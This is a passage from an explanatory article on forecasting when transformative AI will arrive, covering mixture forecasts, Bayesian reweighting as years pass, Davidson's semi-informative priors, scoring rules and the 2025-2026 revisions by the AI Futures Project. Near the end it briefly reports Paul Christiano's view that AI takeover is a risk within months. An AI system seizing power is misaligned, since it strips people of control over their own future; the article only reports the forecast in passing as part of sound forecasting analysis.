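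The panel's dates may be too late for other reasons. In the same survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert expected AI to complete software tasks up to 3.4 hours long with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. METR had already measured 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model before the survey closed. Evidence of this kind is a reason to make the median earlier, and this adjustment is separate from correcting the condition, which makes the median later.

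### Giving a range instead

Ord would rather not summarise such distributions with one number. Kokotajlo's median was four years away when Ord wrote, but Ord thinks almost everyone would understand "four years" as something like three to five. Kokotajlo gave a 10 percent chance of arrival within about a year and a 10 percent chance of a wait of more than 25 years. Ord imagines a policymaker eventually concluding that Kokotajlo has "no idea when it will happen". He thinks this understates how informative the forecast is, but is much closer to its meaning than "four years". An 80 percent interval, here from 2027 to some time after 2050, would at least prevent the misunderstanding.

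Ord writes that academics may intend a named year as a median, but most people treat it as the date after which they can complain that the forecast was wrong. He expects such complaints in 2027, because so many people have heard of the scenario. He also thinks some disagreements about timelines come from people describing different parts of the same distribution. One person warns that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another replies that it will more likely take 10 or 20. Ord's own forecast is consistent with both statements.

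A range can also mislead when the forecast is a mixture. In the invented example, the 10th percentile is 3.0 years and the 90th does not exist, so the 80 percent interval runs from three years to never. The middle 50 percent runs from 4.3 to 18.3 years, but the density is more than six times as high at the start of that period as at the end, and it falls most steeply before year 10. A reader who saw only the range could assume that the risk was roughly equal throughout, and would not know that the late dates depend on a disruption.

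Others accept that timelines are uncertain but think most people should still concentrate on the early dates. One reply to Ord on LessWrong argued that fewer people prepare for early arrival, that plans for it are easier to target because the world will have changed less, and that good preparation matters more because early arrival is more dangerous. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) considers the same kind of argument. It separates the probability of a timeline from its "leverage", the good that a given strategy would do if that timeline turned out to be correct, and doubts that leverage is clearly higher when timelines are short.

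The two quantities affect a plan differently. In the invented example, the milestone has a 33 percent chance of arriving within five years and a 57 percent chance of arriving later. Suppose a year of someone's work does three times as much good if the milestone arrives within five years as it does if the milestone arrives later, and none if it never arrives. Early arrival then accounts for 63 percent of the expected good, even though it is less likely than later arrival. It would account for more than half whenever the work did at least 1.8 times as much good under early arrival as under later arrival.

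This argument can justify working mainly on early-arrival scenarios, but not reporting an earlier date. A forecaster who shifts the date earlier because early arrival matters more treats importance as probability, and a reader who then weights the forecast by importance will count importance twice.

Ord agrees that people should hedge against early arrival, and he recommends that governments and academics do more of it. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk lean strongly that way and may have gone beyond hedging. Founding a research field, training students or writing a book can take years to produce results. Ord nearly did not write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might come too soon, and he has since met many people whom the book brought into the field. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. A new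 book needs roughly five years to have an effect, so it would probably still be in time.

Another reader pointed out that acting on short timelines can do harm if timelines are long, because AI companies use the prospect of imminent AGI to justify pushing the technology forward. The weight to give early dates therefore depends on the action as well as the forecast, so a forecaster with many readers should let them decide it.

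### A template for reporting a mixture

A forecaster can publish everything that these readers need in one small table. This one describes the main invented example:

| | Baseline | Disruption | Never | Whole forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 65% | 25% | 10% | 100% |
| 80 percent interval, in years from now | 2.6 to 9.5 | 12 to 33 | No date | 3.0 to never |
| Chance of arrival within 2 years | 3% | Under 1% | 0% | 2% |
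| Within 5 years | 50% | Under 1% | 0% | 33% |
| Within 10 years | 92% | 4% | 0% | 61% |
| Within 20 years | Over 99% | 50% | 0% | 77% |
| Within 50 years | Over 99% | 99% | 0% | 90% |

The forecaster should put the milestone's definition and any conditions, such as the absence of a deliberate slowdown, directly above the table, and explain what "never" includes. A 10 percent chance that the milestone is impossible and a 10 percent chance that it comes after 2100 call for different plans. For a published forecast, calendar years are better than years from now, because the end date of "within five years" depends on when someone repeats it.

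The branch columns let readers substitute their own weights. Someone who accepts the dates but gives disruption a 40 percent chance and the baseline only 50 can calculate the chance of arrival within ten years as 0.50 × 92 + 0.40 × 4, or about 48 percent. That reader could not have done this from a published median of 7.2 years alone. The forecaster can use the same columns to show how much the forecast depends on the weights. If the baseline's weight could reasonably be anywhere from 55 to 75 percent, with "never" held at 10, the ten-year chance lies between about 52 and 69 percent.

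Many readers will see only a sentence or two of a forecast. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord suggested telling policymakers that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. That wording is easy to remember and gives two dates, but "can't rule out" could mean a 3 percent chance or a 40 percent one. A reader of the AI Futures Project's correction recommended a fixed vocabulary that assigns each such phrase a range of probabilities. Plain numbers are safer, because newspapers won't print the definitions alongside the phrases. For the invented forecast, two sentences are enough: "The chance of arrival is about one in three within five years and three in five within ten. There is a one-in-four chance that a major disruption delays it, probably by more than a decade, and a one-in-ten chance that it never comes."

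If an editor has room for only one number, the chance of arrival by a fixed year is usually better than a median date. That chance always exists, however much weight the forecast puts on "never", and in the two-peaked example it moved by six percentage points while the median jumped five years. The best year to use is one that matters to the reader, such as the end of a parliament or the date when a power station would open.

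The table also helps readers compare forecasts over time if the forecaster keeps the same rows and puts the old figures beside the new ones. The AI Futures Project now lists modal years, medians and median-parameter dates separately, alongside its earlier forecasts. But its medians from before and after August 2026 are not strictly comparable, because it changed its assumption about slowdowns that month.

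## Revising the weights as time passes, and scoring the forecast

A mixture forecast already determines how its weights should change if time passes and the milestone doesn't arrive. Branches in which arrival was likely by now lose weight to branches in which it comes later.

### The update by Bayes' rule

Write S_i(t) = 1 − F_i(t) for the chance that branch i produces no arrival by time t.

1. At the start, the chance that branch i is the real future and that the milestone has not arrived by time t is w_i S_i(t).
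2. Adding these over all branches gives the total chance of no arrival, Σ w_j S_j(t).
3. Dividing the first by the second gives the new weight, w_i S_i(t) / Σ w_j S_j(t).

In the main invented example, the baseline branch has a 50 percent chance of no arrival in five years, so its weight falls from 0.65 to 0.325 if five years pass without arrival. The disruption branch keeps almost all of its 0.25, and the never branch keeps its 0.10. Dividing each by their total, 0.675, gives new weights of 48, 37 and 15 percent. The forecaster also has to remove the dates that have passed from each branch's curve and rescale the rest.

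| Years without arrival (invented example) | Baseline | Disruption | Never | Median remaining wait | Chance of arrival by year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 25% | 10% | 7.2 years | 77% |
| 3 | 61% | 28% | 11% | 5.2 years | 75% |
| 5 | 48% | 37% | 15% | 7.7 years | 66% |
| 10 | 14% | 61% | 25% | 12.5 years | 42% |

The median remaining wait shortens at first, because the baseline's most likely years are approaching and the baseline has lost little weight. It then lengthens as the baseline loses weight. After about 22 years without arrival, the never branch holds more than half of the probability, so there is no median.

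The table assumes that the forecaster learns only that the milestone hasn't arrived. In reality, someone revising the forecast in year 10 would also know whether there had been a war. If there had been no disruption and progress had been slow, the natural explanation would be stagnation, but the example has no stagnation branch. Updating by Bayes' rule can't add one, because a branch that starts with zero weight stays at zero. A forecaster who thinks a scenario is unlikely should therefore still give it a few percent at the start.

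### When a receding date is correct

The median arrival date in the example moves from year 7.2 to year 12.7 after five years, and to year 22.5 after ten. The original forecast implied both shifts, though to an outsider they look like a forecaster's excuses.

At the start, the chance that the milestone arrives by year 20 is 77 percent. There is about a one-in-three chance that it arrives in the first five years, which would raise that figure to 100 percent, and a two-in-three chance that it doesn't, which would lower the figure to 66 percent. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is still 77 percent, so the forecaster has no reason to expect the figure to fall on average. The later date results from the milestone not arriving in the first five years.

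The median date can also move later by more than a year for each year that passes without arrival. If t is the current date and T is the current median date, T moves later at a rate of h(t)/h(T) years per year, where h is the hazard, the chance of arrival per year given no arrival yet. In year 5 the hazard is about 15 percent, and at the median date it is about 5 percent, so the median moves later by roughly three years per year.

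A forecaster might postpone the predicted date instead of updating by Bayes' rule. Suppose someone believes only the baseline branch and announces a median of five years. If five years pass without arrival, that curve implies a median remaining wait of two years. If they announce "five years" again, they have changed their beliefs and should say why. Another forecaster might believe the whole mixture but shift the entire curve later as time passes. After ten years without arrival, this forecaster still gives the baseline 65 percent, when Bayes' rule gives it 14 percent, and puts the chance of arrival by year 20 at 61 percent, when the correct figure is 42 percent.

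A forecaster can repeat the same median wait year after year in good faith, since the median wait for a milestone with a known, constant hazard doesn't change as time passes without it. The only reliable check is to compare the new forecast with the full distribution the forecaster published before, which is one more reason to publish the full distribution.

Uncertainty can also grow. One of the model's authors at the AI Futures Project was asked whether another year of data should narrow the forecast for the Automated Coder. The author replied that it should on average, but that a later forecast might be less certain because it spreads over more years in the right tail. In the invented example, the middle half of the distribution widens from 14 years at the start to 18 years after five years without arrival.

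### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson's 2021 report applies the same procedure to AGI, which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asks what someone should have believed if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much effort researchers were making and whether they had succeeded.

Davidson treats each year, or each 1 percent increase in research effort or computing power, as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. He describes his uncertainty about that chance with a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. The resulting distribution for the number of trials needed is called beta-geometric. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

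1 / (γ + n/α)

Here 1/γ is the chance of success he gave the first trial, and α, the number of "virtual successes", controls how quickly failures lower his estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example where the first-trial chance is 1 in 100. After 100 failures, the chance falls to 1 in 200 if α is 1, but only to 1 in 110 if α is 10, because a higher α means more confidence in the original estimate.

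Davidson was unsure of the first-trial chance too, so he put weights on several such rules and updated the weights. When α is 1, the chance of n failures in a row is (γ − 1)/(γ − 1 + n). In one of his examples, three rules start with equal weight:

| Chance of success in the first year | Chance of 64 failures | Weight at the end of 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 12% | 7% | 18% |
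| 1 in 100 | 61% | 36% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 94% | 56% | 1.5% |

The combined chance by 2036 is 5.4 percent with the updated weights, down from 9.5 percent with equal weights, because the rule that gave early success a higher probability has lost most of its weight.

His central estimate was about an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036. To reach it, he gave initial weights of 30 percent each to rules based on years, researchers' work and computing power, and 10 percent to AGI being impossible. He calculated that the estimate would fall to 4.6 percent if AGI had not arrived by 2025. Both figures are now only of historical interest, because the method does not account for how capable AI systems have become.

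Davidson points out that the initial weights must not take the failures into account, or the forecaster will count them twice. In the invented example, someone who has already cut the baseline weight after a disappointing few years shouldn't then apply the formula to the same years.

He also found that initial overconfidence leads to excessive pessimism later. If the hypothesis that AGI is impossible starts with 20 percent weight, 64 years of failure raise that to 23 percent when the first-year chance was 1 in 300, but to 67 percent when it was 1 in 10. He took this as a strong reason to avoid high first-year chances. The never branch in the invented example grows from 10 to 25 percent in ten years only because the baseline put so much probability on early arrival. A forecaster who finds 25 percent implausible should widen the baseline.

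### What moved the forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Kokotajlo's medians for AGI, as compiled by the AI Futures Project, moved in both directions:

| Date of the forecast | Median for AGI | What he or the group reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | 2030 | An even chance of a "point of no return" by then |
| August 2021 | 2029 | – |
| December 2022 | 2027 | He had recently joined OpenAI |
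| February 2025 | 2028 | An argument about the gaps between benchmarks and real work |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | A discussion with Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | 2030 | Progress somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | – |

Elapsed time alone explains little of the 2025 delay in Kokotajlo's median date for AGI. If a forecaster gives a milestone probability p of arriving in some period and it doesn't arrive, the new median is the date by which the old forecast gave it a (1 + p)/2 chance of arriving. If Kokotajlo gave AGI a 5 percent chance of arriving between April 2025 and January 2026, his median should have moved to the old 52.5 percent date. The curve that Ord described in 2026 rises by more than ten percentage points a year around its median, so elapsed time accounts for about three months of a delay of about two and a half years.

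Lifland's record is similar. In 2022 his median moved from 2060 to 2050, when AI did much better than he had expected on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. In July 2025 it moved from 2031 to 2033, partly because the group had corrected its model and partly because of evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down.

The revisions of 2026 are even clearer cases of new evidence, because they made the dates earlier. A year without arrival can only make a median later. Kokotajlo (2026) gave four reasons for the April revision:

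- METR had published an improved version of its task-length measurements.
- The group had added data from newly tested models.
- He and Lifland now thought the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4 or 4.5 months, instead of every 5.5.
- Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much that he lowered his estimate of the task length needed for the Automated Coder from three years of human work to one.

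The first three reasons concern the pace of progress. The fourth lowers the estimate of how much progress is needed, and it rests on one person's impression of one model. For these reasons, Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, Lifland and colleagues reported that their dates had become only slightly earlier.

Other forecasts changed direction at about the same times. Those of Dario Amodei and the forecasting site Metaculus also moved to later dates during 2025, though Benjamin Todd's moved to earlier ones. In the first months of 2026, many people's forecasts moved to earlier dates.

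### The revisions of November 2026

The latest large revision followed *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which METR estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest in the AI Futures Project, had given a superhuman AI researcher a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. By 10 November, still assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, all of the authors thought 2027 likely. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

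One of their methods is a simple form of Bayesian reweighting. They kept their August model but discarded every simulated future that didn't match a 1.7-fold AI-driven acceleration in November 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in the remaining futures was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the median became later, because a higher starting point implies slower growth from May to November. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

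Discarding every future that doesn't match the measurement treats the measurement as exact, which can greatly affect the result. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives 4 percent to a fast branch and 96 percent to a slower one, then reads a report of rapid progress. The fast branch rises to 29 percent if such a report is ten times as likely in that branch, and to 81 percent if it is a hundred times as likely. The forecaster therefore has to judge how often such a report would appear even if progress were slower.

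There are reasons to think it might. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 times with other companies' models included.

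Tadepalli suggests that faster growth in the compute used for experiments may also explain part of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but did not rule out this explanation. If Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as the trend implied, progress would be about 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. Tadepalli also doubts staff reports that AI made them up to 12 times faster, because even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, their answers implied a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

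If Tadepalli is right, the observed pace is also fairly likely in futures where AI isn't about to automate research, so it should shift the weights less. Even so, the AI Futures Project's August forecasts were probably too slow. Its model also gave the result such a low probability that the model itself may be wrong, and filtering the simulations can't fix that.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that Paul Christiano sees a risk of AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz thinks many people should have made these revisions months earlier, because AI companies were already describing the acceleration. His complaint follows from the principle that a forecaster who can tell which way the next revision will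 go should make it now. The same principle justifies a receding date.

### What one arrival date can show

If the milestone arrives, people can use two standard scores to judge whose forecast was best. Both compare a forecast's whole distribution with the actual date.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability density the forecaster gave to the actual date, and higher is better. Forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting what they believe. For example, if someone believes an event has probability p and reports q, their expected score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is highest when q = p.

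The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the forecaster's cumulative curve with a curve that is 0 before the actual date x and 1 from then on:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1{t ≥ x})² dt

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the squared error of the forecast "it will have arrived by t", added up over every date t. It is measured in years, and lower is better. Probability placed near the actual arrival date improves the CRPS, while the logarithmic score depends only on the density at the date itself.

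A never branch can make the CRPS infinite. The invented forecast's cumulative curve levels off at 90 percent, so after an arrival it stays at least 10 points too low forever, and the squared errors add up without limit. The scorer therefore has to stop at a fixed date. The table below gives scores up to year 50 for the full mixture and for the baseline branch alone, reported as a complete forecast.

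| Invented outcome | Log score, baseline only | Log score, mixture | CRPS, baseline only | CRPS, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival in year 4 | −1.7 | −2.1 | 0.8 years | 3.4 years |
| Arrival in year 18 | −6.4 | −4.2 | 10.8 years | 5.8 years |

If the milestone arrives in year 4, the person who ignored disruption does better on both scores, but a single outcome doesn't show that ignoring it was reasonable. If the baseline forecaster had published a forecast conditional on no major disruption, and one had occurred, the fair choice would be to leave the forecast unscored because its condition had failed.

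One arrival date is also poor evidence about the size of a weight. Suppose the first forecaster gives disruption the invented 25 percent, while a rival gives it 40 percent and the baseline 50 percent. Arrival in year 4 would favour the first forecaster by a factor of only 1.3, and arrival in year 18 would favour the rival by about 1.5. The milestone will arrive at most once, but even if the first forecaster's weights were correct, it would take nearly 60 independent forecasts of this kind, on average, to favour them by 20 to 1.

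### Testing the weights before the milestone arrives

A forecaster can get evidence sooner by stating in advance how likely a visible signal is in each branch. In the invented example, the signal is that the world's largest training run stops growing for 18 months at some point in the first three years. The forecaster gives this a 10 percent chance in the baseline branch, 60 percent in the disruption branch and 30 percent in the never branch. For simplicity, the example assumes that the signal doesn't change the dates within a branch.

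| After three years without arrival | Baseline | Disruption | Never | Median remaining wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the signal | 61% | 28% | 11% | 5.2 years |
| The signal has occurred | 23% | 64% | 13% | 15.4 years |
| The signal has not occurred | 74% | 15% | 11% | 3.7 years |

Three years without arrival barely change the weights, but the signal changes them a lot. If the signal is absent, the baseline's weight rises above its original 65 percent, even though the milestone still hasn't arrived.

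Simply waiting for a war or a ban is a much slower test. A forecaster who puts the annual hazard of disruption at 2 percent expects five quiet years with a probability of 90 percent, and one who puts it at 8 percent still gives them 67 percent. Earlier signs would be more useful, but each can mislead:

| Signal | Branch it supports | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The largest training runs stop growing | Disruption or stagnation | Companies may have moved the compute to experiments |
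| Export controls reduce chip sales | Disruption | The chips may go to the leading companies instead |
| A blockade of or fighting around Taiwan | Disruption | AI slows only after a lag, so a near milestone may come first |
| A law or treaty limits training | Disruption | Governments may be acting because progress is unusually fast |

Export controls tightened in November 2026. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that Nvidia stopped sending AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after new American restrictions, having already stopped sales to China. This is weak evidence of disruption for the Automated Coder, which depends on the leading company, because an American company may now find chips easier to buy. It matters more for a forecast about AI in the restricted countries. Even there, the restrictions do not necessarily mean a shortage, since the same page cites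 a report of unapproved Nvidia chips in Chinese data centres.

The stagnation scenario has a clearer test. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's early-2026 data, estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete was growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. The post predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of companies' compute spending and could no longer grow so quickly. If that happens, a stagnation branch that rests on limits to compute should gain weight. METR's autumn estimate for Anthropic is evidence against a slowdown so far, but one could still come in 2027.

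Forecasters can also score predictions about intermediate results, which arrive often enough to reveal a pattern. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would reach 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. He also gave a 7 percent chance that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics, by December 2027. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, which would give him a logarithmic score of −2.7, compared with −0.7 for someone who had said 50 percent. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median date for such a result was about 2054.

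These results are evidence about the speed of the baseline branch but not about the chance of a war. They also don't necessarily apply to other milestones. Progress in mathematics was years ahead of what Todd and most other forecasters expected, but they correctly predicted no large effects on employment or economic output by now.
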